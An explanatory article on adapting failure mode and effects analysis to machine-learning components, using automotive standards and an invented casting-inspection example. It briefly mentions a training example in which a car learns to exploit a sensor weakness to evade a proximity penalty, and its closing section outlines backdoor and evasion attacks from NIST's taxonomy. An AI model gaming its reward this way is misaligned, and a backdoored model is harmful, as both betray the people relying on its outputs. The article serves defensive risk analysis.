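# Failure mode and effects analysis for machine-learning components

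## What FMEA does, and what changes when a component is learned from data

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how a product could fail and how much that would matter, ideally before the product exists. A team goes through a system part by part, or a process step by step. For each part or step, the team lists the ways it could fail to do its job, traces each failure to its consequences, and rates the failures to decide which need work first. The team records the analysis in a table called the worksheet, with one row for each combination of failure mode and cause.

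Younus, Kabir and colleagues trace FMEA to a procedure that the United States armed forces issued in 1949 (*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, 2025). Barsalou writes that it reached the car industry in the 1970s through Ford, and was later used for medical products and in health-care facilities (*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, 2022).

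Most of the vocabulary comes from three documents. The oldest is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-1629A. The Department withdrew it in August 1998, but its definitions and formula remain in use. The general international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (IEC 60812:2018), which covers items and processes of any kind and is still the current edition. Car makers and their suppliers use the AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook (2019), which the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) wrote together.

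### The worksheet, one column at a time

A row begins with an item and its function, meaning what the item is meant to do and the requirement it has to meet. The failure mode is how the item fails to perform that function. The cause is what produces the failure mode, such as a design defect, wear or misuse. The effect is the consequence of the failure mode, and MIL-STD-1629A provides for effects at three levels: the item itself, the assembly above it, and the whole system.

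Cause, mode and effect are positions in a chain, so the same event can be any of the three, depending on the level of analysis. A bent bracket is a failure mode in an analysis of the bracket and a cause in an analysis of the motor it sits in. Teams that do not set the level at the start end up with overlapping rows.

Next come the controls already in place. Prevention controls make the cause less likely to arise; detection controls catch the cause or the failure mode before it does damage. The team then gives three ratings, each from 1 to 10:

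- Severity (S) rates the effect, and 10 stands for a danger to life or limb.
- Occurrence (O) rates how often the cause arises, and 10 means very often.
- Detection (D) rates the detection controls, and it runs the way newcomers do not expect: 10 means that the failure will probably get through unnoticed.

The product S × O × D is the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The last columns hold the recommended action, the person responsible, the deadline, and the new ratings once the action is complete.

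The row in the table below, for a car's electric window, shows how the columns are used. The motor's commutation system passes current to one pair of coils after another to keep the motor turning. Carbon brushes carry the current, and a small plastic body called the brush card holds them in place. Younus and colleagues reproduce the row, up to the severity rating, from an example in the AIAG and VDA handbook. The controls, the other two ratings and the action are invented to complete it.

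| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Commutation system of the window-lifter motor |
| Function | Carry current between the coil pairs of the motor |
| Failure mode | The system intermittently connects the wrong coils |
| Cause | The brush card bends where it touches the carbon brush |
| Effect | Torque and speed of the motor are too low |
| Severity | 6 |
| Prevention control | Stiffness calculation for the brush card at high temperature |
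| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detection control | Endurance test of prototype motors, with torque measurement |
| Detection | 3 |
| RPN | 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 |
| Recommended action | Add a stiffening rib to the brush card and repeat the endurance test |

If the rib works and the team lowers occurrence from 4 to 2, the RPN falls to 36. Severity stays at 6, because a motor with the wrong coils connected is just as weak as before. Lowering severity usually requires changing the system around the part, for instance by adding a backup component.

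When filling in the effect column under MIL-STD-1629A, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system. If a failure is undetectable, the analyst must also consider what a second failure would do alongside it, because the undetected failure may remain in the system for a long time.

### Design FMEA, process FMEA and FMECA

A design FMEA examines how parts could fail even if the factory made them exactly to the drawing, like the brush card above. A process FMEA examines the steps in making the product. For example, the item might be welding, the failure mode a bad weld, and the cause a wrong current setting on the machine. The design FMEA normally comes first. For a model learned from data, the process FMEA covers data collection, training and release.

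FMECA is FMEA with a criticality analysis added. The wording of IEC 60812, which BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* gives in full, is generous: an analysis counts as FMECA once its ranking takes in at least the severity of the consequences. On that reading many ordinary automotive worksheets would qualify. The Department of Defense meant something narrower, a ranking by severity and probability together. It put severity into four categories, from Category I (death or loss of the weapon system) through Category II (severe injury, or major damage that ends the mission) and Category III (minor injury or damage) to Category IV (unscheduled maintenance only). Within a category, a criticality number then ranks the failure modes:

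C = β · α · λ · t

- C is the criticality number of one failure mode in one severity category.
- β is the probability that the failure mode, once it has happened, leads to the loss that defines the category. It is 1 for a certain loss, between 0.10 and 1 for a probable one, at most 0.10 for a possible one, and 0 for no effect.
- α is the failure mode ratio, the share of the part's failures that take this form. If the list of modes is complete, the α values of a part add up to 1.
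- λ is the failure rate of the part, usually in failures per million hours.
- t is the operating time in the mission phase, in hours or in number of cycles.

In the standard's example, an electronic part has a base failure rate of 0.10 per million hours. Three multipliers adjust it for application (1.5), environment (40) and quality (1.2), so λ = 0.10 × 1.5 × 40 × 1.2 = 7.2 per million hours. The mission phase lasts one hour and β is 0.5. Two of the part's failure modes are in Category II, with α = 0.3 and α = 0.2. The first has C = 0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 × 1 = 1.08 and the second has C = 0.72, so the part's total for that category is 1.80. A third mode accounts for half of the part's failures (α = 0.5), but it is in Category IV, so the sum excludes it.

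The numbers are less precise than they look, because β is the analyst's judgement, and so is α where no data exist. The Department of Defense itself advised engineers to use the numbers only to set relative priorities. Where no failure rate was available, it allowed five verbal levels of probability, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely".

### The handbook of 2019

Before 2019 a supplier with customers in both Detroit and Stuttgart had to rate the same part on two sets of tables. The joint handbook ended that. It also put the work into a fixed order of seven steps, which AIAG (2019) named in its announcement and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from VDA's quality management centre, describes in outline:

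1. Planning and preparation: the team sets the boundaries of the analysis and picks an earlier FMEA to start from.
2. Structure analysis: it breaks the product into elements with a block diagram, or the process into steps with a flow diagram.
3. Function analysis: it assigns functions and requirements to every element.
4. Failure analysis: it derives possible failures from those functions and links them into chains of cause, mode and effect.
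5. Risk analysis: it records the existing controls, rates S, O and D, and reads off the priority for action.
6. Optimization: it agrees on actions, names the people responsible, sets deadlines, and checks whether the actions worked.
7. Results documentation: it reports the results to management, customers and suppliers.

The handbook also has a supplement, FMEA-MSR, for faults that the vehicle has to notice and handle while a customer is driving it.

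Step 5 now uses action-priority tables instead of the RPN, which gives the three ratings equal weight. In an example from Barsalou, a threat to life with good detection (S = 10, O = 6, D = 2) and a barely noticeable flaw with no detection (S = 2, O = 6, D = 10) both have an RPN of 120. The tables give severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection, so they rate the first case "high" and the second "low". These labels rank actions rather than measure risk. If the priority is high, the team must act or justify in writing why the present controls suffice, but a low priority requires neither.

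### A component that comes out of training

Somebody drew the brush card, but people design a learned component only in part. Its core is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and an algorithm sets the parameters in a process called training. Most often, the algorithm works through examples (the training data), each paired with the right answer (the label), and adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come close to the labels.

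Test data are labeled examples that the developers keep out of training. They run the trained model on these examples and count the outputs that don't match the labels. The count is an estimate of how well the model will do on new inputs, provided those inputs resemble the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in use and those in the training or test data. Even a new lamp above the conveyor can cause it.

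The conveyor belongs to a constructed example, and all of its figures are invented. A line makes 10,000 brake castings a day, of which 100 have cracks. Ninety of these have open cracks, which are comparatively easy to see, and ten have hairline cracks. A camera photographs every casting, a model trained on labelled photographs judges whether the casting is cracked, and the line removes those it judges cracked. The developers tested the model on 1,000 cracked castings, with these results:

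| | Open cracks | Hairline cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked castings per day on the line | 90 | 10 |
| Cracked castings in the test | 900 | 100 |
| Missed in the test | 9 | 11 |

The test contained no sound castings, so it gives no figure for good castings that the line would throw away by mistake.

### Which assumptions come under strain

MIL-STD-1629A was written for hardware and explicitly excludes software from its scope. In the car industry, by contrast, VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) requires risk analysis to cover AI models and includes FMEA among the methods, though it says that FMEA in its current form has limitations when the risk comes from software. Much of the difficulty in applying FMEA to a learned component comes from four assumptions behind the method. Ordinary software also strains some of these assumptions, though generally less.

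FMEA needs a stated function. The Department of Defense required contractors to define failure through performance parameters and allowable limits for each output, and the handbook's seven steps derive failures from functions. This is easy for the brush card, since a drawing gives its dimensions and tolerances. The function "remove cracked castings" is harder to define because nobody has written down which patterns in a photograph count as a crack. The labelled examples stand in for that definition, and where two inspectors would label the same faint line differently, the function is not clearly defined. VDA warns that FMEA leaves out any risk that arises from unspecified states. An engineer can at least narrow this gap in conventional code by writing a better specification, but much of the camera model's specification consists of labelled photographs.

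The worksheet also works best when each item has a short list of failure modes. MIL-STD-1629A has six typical ones for the analyst to check:

- operation too early
- failure to start on time
- intermittent operation
- failure to stop on time
- loss of output
- degraded output

Some of these also apply to the camera model, because the computer can crash or answer too late. But the failure that matters most, a wrong judgement about a casting, is grouped under "degraded output" with every other wrong judgement. The team can split that entry by kind of input (hairline cracks, cracks in shadow, cracks under a film of oil), but the list has no natural end, so nobody can claim that the α values cover everything. Experience with similar parts usually helps, but new kinds of learned component often have little history of failures. Younus and colleagues observe that naming modes and causes becomes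 speculative without that history.

The criticality formula is valid only if the failure rate λ is constant over time. The rate can differ between environments, and in the worked example the environment alone multiplied it by 40. But the engineer could look that multiplier up in a handbook, because many similar parts had already served under similar conditions. For software in general, VDA finds that no reliable failure probabilities exist. A trained model whose parameters nobody changes does not wear out, and it will normally give the same answer to the same photograph every time. Its errors depend on which photographs it receives. The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the castings, and a change in the foundry can shift it overnight even if the model stays the same. The 9 and 11 misses in the test were counted on the test castings, so applying those results to the production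 line requires further justification.

The last assumption is that a failure can be observed. MIL-STD-1629A includes this in its definition of a failure mode, "the manner by which a failure is observed". A driver notices a window that creeps upwards. But when the camera model misses a crack, it outputs "not cracked", as it does for a sound casting, and the line carries on. Such silent failures are the usual form of error for the camera model, because a wrong answer looks like a right one until somebody checks the casting by other means. Hardware has hidden failures as well, but the Department of Defense standard treated them as a special case, with a separate term and procedure for undetectable failures.

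## Deciding what counts as a failure when there is no complete specification

Negating the function "remove cracked castings" gives the failure mode "a cracked casting stays on the line", but does not define what counts as a crack. Engineers often train a model because they lack such a definition. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and find only partial answers.

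Training examples do not replace a specification, because a specification also covers inputs that nobody has met yet, whereas a training set is finite and nobody can guarantee that it represents the remaining cases. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. They estimated that about half of the methods in each group no longer apply without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the model's inner workings.

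### Insufficiency, error and failure

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) offers a useful set of terms. It covers deep neural networks (DNNs) that detect objects for highly automated driving (HAD). DNNs are models built from many layers of simple calculations.

- An insufficiency is a latent weakness of the network, such as poor performance on inputs unlike the training data, or sensitivity to dirt on the lens.
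- An error is a measurable malfunction of the network. It occurs when particular inputs, the triggering data, expose an insufficiency. Examples are a missed object, a wrong position, an unreliable confidence value and an answer that comes too late.
- A failure is a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as needless braking.

If the item in the worksheet is the network, the insufficiency belongs in the cause column, the error in the failure-mode column and the failure in the effect column. A team that doesn't sort the terms this way can easily end up with "lack of robustness" as a failure mode, whose occurrences nobody can count. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that these terms have no consistent meaning across standards, and in the definitions it adopts, an error can also be a human action. The team should therefore write its definitions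 into the FMEA.

Sämann and colleagues stress that not every error leads to a failure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works this out for an aircraft system that warns the crew when the plane taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. A network looks for the sign in a run of 12 images, and the software behind it confirms a sign if at least 6 of the images contain a detection. The component therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. The safety target is at most 2 such failures in 10,000 taxi operations, and Pai requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. If M is the number of misses in the run, the probability of a failure at that limit is:

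P(M ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, i) · 0.1^i · 0.9^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005

That is a quarter of what the target allows, so a network that misses one image in ten is good enough if its misses are independent across the 12 images, as the formula assumes. If all the misses instead came from worn signs that the network missed in every image, it would miss the sign in 10% of taxi operations, which is 500 times the target.

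The casting line has no such cushion. It takes one photograph per casting, so every missed crack lets a cracked casting through.

### Is "wrong output" the only failure mode?

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that learned components have no distinctive failure modes, although they can have faults that ordinary code cannot, in the training set or the learning algorithm. They argue that such a fault can only raise the error rate, so it always leads to the same kind of failure, "an incorrect output for some input". Because most failures of ordinary software also take this form, Salay et al. conclude that the existing rules for failure analysis apply unchanged.

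An earlier passage in Salay and colleagues' own paper is in tension with this. They refer to "unique ways an ML component can fail" and describe a car that is penalised during training for driving too close to others. The car might then learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. They fit this behaviour into their scheme by tracing it to a fault in the reward.

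More recent lists are longer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) counts brittleness, miscalibration, shortcut learning and hallucination as failures of the model. Part of the disagreement is about which items are failures and which are causes of failures. In the terms of Sämann and colleagues, brittleness and shortcut learning (reliance on a cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer) are insufficiencies, which are causes that become visible through wrong outputs. Miscalibration means that the model's confidence values do not match how often it is right. It is harder to classify as a wrong output, because a correct answer can carry a misleading confidence value. A late answer does not fit well either, but ordinary software can be late too. Salay and colleagues are mostly right on the narrow question of whether the failure modes are new.

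Whether "wrong output" is any use in a worksheet is a different matter. Suppose the team enters it for the casting camera. The effect is either a sound casting in the scrap bin or a cracked brake part in a car, so no single severity rating fits. The choice of control is just as unclear. If the model computes a score and outputs "cracked" above some threshold, a lower threshold catches more cracks and scraps more sound castings, while a higher one does the reverse. More specific rows give the analyst something to work with:

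| Failure mode | Possible cause | Control to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Anything from the lamp to the labels | None in particular |
| Model outputs "not cracked" for a hairline crack | Crack is narrower than one pixel | Camera with higher resolution |
| Model outputs "not cracked" for a crack under oil | Few oily castings in the training data | Washing station before the camera |
| Model outputs "cracked" for a sound casting | Training labels that confuse scratches with cracks | Second check of the labels |

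The test results also support giving open and hairline cracks separate rows. The model missed 1% of the open cracks and 11% of the hairline cracks, and a single row would show only the combined figure of 2%. So the 2017 claim holds for types of failure but gives little help in filling in a worksheet. Published catalogues already divide failures into modes, but each entry still needs a rule for deciding whether a given output counts.

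### Agreement with labels

The simplest rule counts an output as wrong if it differs from the label. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, put the idea formally. They represent a perception task as a function T, which gives the correct output T(x) for every input x. A misperception is an input x together with an output y for which

y ≠ T(x)

Under this definition, each test image either produces a failure or does not, so failures are easy to count. But the definition assumes that every input has one right answer, T(x), and in practice the label has to stand in for it.

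Labels are sometimes wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten test sets. It also found that larger models reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones, so a model's output can match the label even though both are wrong. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) reports a significant number of label errors in KITTI, the street-scene dataset used as ground truth for the case study in *The missing link*.

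On the casting line, the effect of a label error depends on its direction. If inspectors label a sound casting "cracked" and the model correctly outputs "not cracked", the test counts a miss that never happened. If they label a cracked casting "sound", it never enters the test on 1,000 cracked castings, so the test leaves out the cracks they overlooked, which are probably the faintest.

Some inputs have no agreed answer. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a check of 13,450 photographs, mostly of wild animals, from the image collection ImageNet. Working with ecologists, the researchers found that 12% of the labels were wrong and that many of the classes were ambiguous or overlapped. If a photograph fits two classes, T(x) has no single value, and the count of misperceptions depends on which class the annotator picked.

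### Partial specifications

Even where nobody can define the right answer, people can often rule out some wrong ones. Salay and Czarnecki call this a partial specification, a constraint that all pairs of input and output must satisfy. Their examples concern a pedestrian detector:

- Necessary condition: a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. (The paper of 2017 said 9 feet.)
- Sufficient condition: a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian. The converse does not hold, because a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian too.
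- Invariant: some change g to the input must leave the output F unchanged, so F(g(x)) = F(x). For instance, shifting the image by one pixel must not alter the answer.
- Context: a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin.
- Probabilistic constraint: the heights of detected pedestrians should follow a known distribution. This cannot show that a single output is wrong, but it can show that a large batch deviates.

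Violations can be counted, and many of the checks need no labels, so they can also run while the component is in use. But the checks miss any wrong answer that satisfies the constraints. For example, a casting model that misses the same hairline crack in the original photograph and in a rotated copy passes the invariance check. Salay and Czarnecki also point to a grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines "pedestrian" in terms of "leg" and "head", which also lack complete specifications.

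*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a more recent variant, the perception contract. For each true state of the system, the contract gives a set of acceptable outputs. An inaccurate output counts as a failure only if it falls outside this set. With a suitable contract, engineers can prove a property of the whole system, such as that a car stays in its lane. The proof depends on the model meeting the contract, which engineers can check only on data.

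### Human performance as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change in an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's output. To find out how much change people tolerate, they showed about 2,000 participants photographs with eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur and noise. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and had to choose between "car" and "not car". The researchers measured visible change on a scale from 0 to 1 and identified the point at which human performance dropped. For frost on ImageNet photographs, human accuracy held until visible change reached 0.84.

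Hu and colleagues derive two requirements from this. Correctness-preservation requires that the model's accuracy not drop when inputs change within the range that people tolerate. Prediction-preservation requires that its answers stay about as stable across that range as they do under minimal changes. Only correctness-preservation needs labels to test.

Both requirements concern how a change affects the model, so a model that was poor to begin with can pass. In a small example from the paper, a model satisfies correctness-preservation by classifying one of three original photographs correctly and a third of the altered ones. The thresholds are also specific to one kind of image. The limit for frost was 0.61 on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. If inspectors cannot see a hairline crack in a photograph of a casting, this standard does not count missing it as a failure, even though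 the brake can still break.

### Hazardous patterns of error

*The missing link* counts only the errors that could contribute to an accident. It uses the pattern FN20 (FN for "false negative") for frames in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres of the car. A pattern can also cover a whole drive. For example, 30FN20 applies if at least 30% of the moments in the drive show such a miss. FN20 ignores a missed car 100 metres away, although that is still a misperception.

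In the case study, a car approaches a stopped vehicle and has to brake. Salay and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a 0.48-second gap in braking, or 5 frames at 10 frames per second, leads to a collision. The tracking software keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames. A hazardous gap therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.

The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes. After adding a margin for sampling error, Salay and colleagues estimated an upper bound of about 1 in 87,000 on the chance of 14 or more misses during an approach of 55 frames. For crowded scenes, the measured miss rate was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but the bound rose to about 1 in 500 because they had only 67 crowded frames and needed a much wider margin.

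This lets analysts count what matters for the hazard, but the count depends on the rest of the car. A different tracker or better brakes would change the number 14. The pattern also includes some harmless cases, such as two separate runs of nine misses, and leaves out every hazard the analysts did not think of. The calculation again assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

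### Writing a testable failure mode

None of these substitutes is enough alone, but a team can combine them to define "misses a crack" precisely enough that two people would count the same failures. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the casting example.

1. Name the item and the output that counts. The item is the model, and the output is "not cracked", on which the line acts without a further check.
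2. Choose a reference that does not depend on the photograph. Here it is a magnetic-particle test, in which an inspector magnetises the casting and iron powder gathers along any crack. A powder line of at least 3 mm counts as a crack.
3. Settle disputed cases in advance. If two inspectors disagree about a powder line, the team counts it as a crack, because scrapping a sound casting costs less than shipping a cracked one. It also records how often this happens, since frequent disputes mean that the definition in step 2 needs work.
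4. State which inputs the row covers. Hairline cracks, here those narrower than 0.1 mm, and open cracks get separate rows because the miss rates and the controls differ. Both rows apply to dry castings, and oily ones get their own.
5. State how many errors make a failure. With one photograph per casting, the answer is one. If the line took three photographs and removed the casting after a single "cracked", a failure would be three misses on the same casting.
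6. Try the wording out. Two people who did not write it go through the same 50 castings and the model's outputs, and each marks the failures. If their marks differ, the team returns to step 2.

The failure mode for hairline cracks now reads: "For a dry casting with a crack narrower than 0.1 mm and a powder line of at least 3 mm, the model outputs 'not cracked'." The developers' figure of 11 misses in 100 belongs in this row only if the magnetic-particle test confirms that those 100 castings meet the definition. The team should also test a sample of the castings that inspectors labelled sound, to check for cracks the inspectors missed.

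## Listing failure modes: the published catalogues

A testable definition settles one row of the worksheet, but the team still has to find the others. For hardware, it would start from the typical failures of similar parts. Researchers and public agencies have published comparable lists for machine learning since 2019, which save a team a lot of work. But many of the "failure modes" they list are really causes, so copying them straight into the worksheet creates problems.

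### Causes, failure modes and effects

For a car's pedestrian detector, "biased data", "distribution shift" and "overfitting" (fitting the training examples so closely that the model does worse on new ones) are causes. "Misses pedestrians at dusk" is a failure mode, and "no braking" is an effect. A complete row might read: the training images include few dusk scenes, so the detector misses pedestrians at dusk and the car does not brake.

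*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard, is one of the earliest catalogues. It lists 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones. The unintentional failures include "distributional shifts", which is a cause, and "incomplete testing", which is a gap in the controls. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI system into 11 layers and gives "representative failure modes" for each. These include drift and mislabelled data for the data layer, and overfitting and hallucinations (generated false statements) for the model layer. Of these four, only hallucinations are visible in an output.

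The mix-up matters because the team fills in the other columns from the failure mode. If the team enters "overfitting" as the failure mode, nobody can trace it to an effect, since an overfitted model still gives the right answer for many inputs.

*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) quotes a car industry rule of thumb that failure modes are "measured in the same unit as the function". A pedestrian detector outputs the presence and position of people, so its failure modes have to be missing a person, reporting one who isn't there, or reporting one in the wrong place.

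It also helps to ask whether the entry could be true while every output is correct. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a road sign that orders drivers to stop but looks like nothing in the training data. The network may recognise the sign anyway, in which case there is a cause but no failure. It may confuse the sign with another that also means "stop", which is a failure mode without a dangerous effect. Or it may not recognise the sign at all, which is a failure mode with a dangerous effect, because the car does not stop.

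Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch describe nearly the same chain as Sämann and colleagues, but add the source of the network's weakness, which they call a "safety concern". In this example, the concern is that the training data contained no similar signs, and the trigger is that the car meets such a sign. Both go in the worksheet's cause column, because neither produces the failure alone.

### Deriving failure modes from the output

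In the generic procedure that *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out, the team establishes the failure modes first and looks for their causes afterwards. The AIAG and VDA handbook offers seven types of function failure to start from:

- no function
- partial function
- degraded function (performance falls over time)
- intermittent function
- unintended function
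- exceeding function (operation above the acceptable threshold)
- delayed function

Campean and colleagues added "early function" to the list and adapted it to systems with a learned component. Their main step is to identify whether each output is continuous or categorical. A continuous output, such as a distance, can be too large or too small. A categorical output takes one of a fixed set of values, so it cannot be too large, and a degraded value is the same as a wrong one. They therefore drop "exceeding" and "degraded" for categorical outputs and classify a wrong value as "partial function".

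They tried this on a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. The sign-recognition system has two outputs, the speed limit (categorical) and the distance to the sign (continuous), and it must finish its calculation before the next image arrives. A wrong limit counts as a partial function, an overestimated distance as an exceeding function, and a calculation that takes too long as a delayed function. The team analyses the two outputs separately because the distance can be right even when the limit is wrong.

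The result fits drivers' complaints that such systems brake harshly after reading too low a limit and speed after missing a sign. But Campean and colleagues knew of those complaints beforehand, and they analysed a concept without any particular model or data. The case shows that the types can describe the failures of such a feature, but not that they lead a team to failures it would otherwise have overlooked.

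Two limits become clear on the casting line. "Partial function" covers both a missed crack and a false alarm, so the team has to split it by output and then by kind of casting, as it did for hairline cracks. Dropping "degraded function" also hides gradual decline. If dirt builds up on the lens, each missed crack is just one wrong answer, but the share of cracks missed rises gradually over the months. The team should keep a row for this decline, with a failure mode defined by the number of misses per week.

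### Causes in the data

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) is the richest source for the cause column. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions about deep-learning programs and interviewed 20 developers and researchers. They derived 92 types of fault in five groups: the model's structure, the shape and format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to software libraries. They classified each fault by its root cause and deliberately excluded its effects.

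The entries on data quality include too little training data, wrong labels, classes with too few examples, and images unrelated to the task. In a survey of another 21 developers, 95% had met problems with training data, and 61% of the severity ratings for these problems were "critical". Those ratings reflect how serious the problems were for the developers, so the team cannot use them in the severity column, which rates harm to users.

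Each entry is useful only once it is tied to something concrete in the project. "Unbalanced training data" could apply to almost any project, but "40 of the 20,000 training photographs show oily castings" leads directly to a failure mode (misses cracks under oil) and an action (photograph more oily castings). These figures are invented, but a team can get real ones by counting its own photographs.

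Abrecht and colleagues list 14 safety concerns, four of them about data. One of the four is leakage, which means that information from the test set has entered development, for example because nearly identical frames of one video ended up in both the training and the test data. Leakage makes the test result too good but does not make the network worse, so it belongs next to the detection control whose result it undermines rather than in the cause column.

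### Causes in training

A developer told Humbatova and colleagues about a program that loaded images with the colour channels first instead of last. The program still ran, and the developer never understood how. Another developer found that a learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the parameters) off by a factor of 10 or 100 could reduce accuracy by 10 to 15%. Neither fault stops the program, so the team can detect them only from the quality of the outputs.

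A subtler cause is the choice of loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the standard loss function for classification does not weight mistakes by how dangerous they are, although it is far worse for a car to mistake a person for road than a bus for a truck. A network can therefore reach a low loss and still make dangerous mistakes too often.

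Later researchers have used the 92 types as a reference list. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) compares faulty programs with their repaired versions and labels each change with a type from the taxonomy, assigning several types where a repair changed several things. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) includes a model for handwritten digits with four faults at once: the wrong activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output), the wrong loss function, a poor learning rate and a poor number of training rounds. A worksheet would give each cause its own row, and a team that fixed only one might see little improvement. Most training faults fit better in the process FMEA, which has a template with pre-filled rows.

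### Distribution shift

Distribution shift appears in nearly every catalogue. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in which researchers trained two programs to reach a goal in a simulated world without touching lava. Both learned to do so, but they no longer avoided the lava after the researchers moved it slightly. In FMEA terms, the change in the lava's position is the cause and the path through the lava is the failure mode.

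Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two forms that call for different controls. In a domain mismatch, the development data differ from the inputs in use from the start, perhaps because they came from another camera or a simulator. The team can look for such differences before release. In a shift over time, the world or the sensor changes afterwards. Their example is electric scooters, which do not appear in older data sets, so a detector would probably classify a rider as a pedestrian. Only monitoring in use can detect such a change.

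The AI-FMEA table in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* is closer to a worksheet than the other catalogues are. Each of its 12 rows gives a failure mode, typical causes, detection signals and controls, but no effects or ratings. The first row lists "distribution/concept drift" as the failure mode and new users, sensors, policies and document collections as the causes. A team can use this row if it replaces the failure mode, because "drift" is only a general name for what connects the cause to the failure. On the casting line, the cause would be "new lamp above the conveyor" and the failure mode would be "outputs 'not cracked' for cracks in the lamp's glare".

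### Adversarial input

An adversarial input is one that somebody has designed to make the model fail. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give each type of attack a number. For models that classify or predict, the integrity attacks include:

- evasion (NISTAML.022), in which the attacker alters the input while the model is in use
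- targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), in which the attacker tampers with training so that the model fails on particular inputs
- backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), in which the tampering makes the model fail whenever the input contains a secret trigger

The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues has a separate branch for models that generate text or images, with entries such as prompt injection. It does not cover accidental flaws. Anyone who cites its numbers should check for a newer version, because NIST announced on the catalogue's publication page in June 2025 that there is an error on the page with the index for predictive models.

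A patch on a stop sign can lead to the same failure mode (the detector misses the sign) and the same effect (the car does not stop) as dirt on the sign. The rows differ in occurrence. For accidental causes, the probability of failure is a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · f(x)

Here p(x) is the share of inputs in normal use that are x, and f(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Very rare inputs add little to the sum. But an attacker chooses x, so an attack works if f(x) = 1 for even one input the attacker can find and produce, however small p(x) is.

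Suppose a smudge of a certain shape makes the casting model miss an open crack, and one casting in 100,000 has such a smudge by accident. With 90 open cracks a day, the smudge hides 90 / 100,000 = 0.0009 cracks a day, or about one every three years. The team would rightly give this cause a very low occurrence rating. Now suppose a foundry worker whose bonus depends on the scrap rate discovers the smudge and paints it on every open crack. It then hides 90 cracks a day, although the model has not changed.

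Attacks also defeat controls that work against accidents. The aircraft system that looks for a "No Entry" sign can tolerate scattered misses, but a patch on the sign appears in all 12 images. Ordinary test data also fail to reveal a backdoor, because a model with one performs well on them. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limits only when the signs had a special sticker. In 7 of the 11 attacks on their list, the attacker does not breach any access rule in the traditional sense, so ordinary access controls often do not help either.

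Still, a team can devote too much of its worksheet to attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a stop sign knocked over by the wind is a more realistic danger than one altered by an attacker. A team that fills six rows with adversarial patches and none with fallen signs has its priorities wrong, unless someone stands to gain from an attack.

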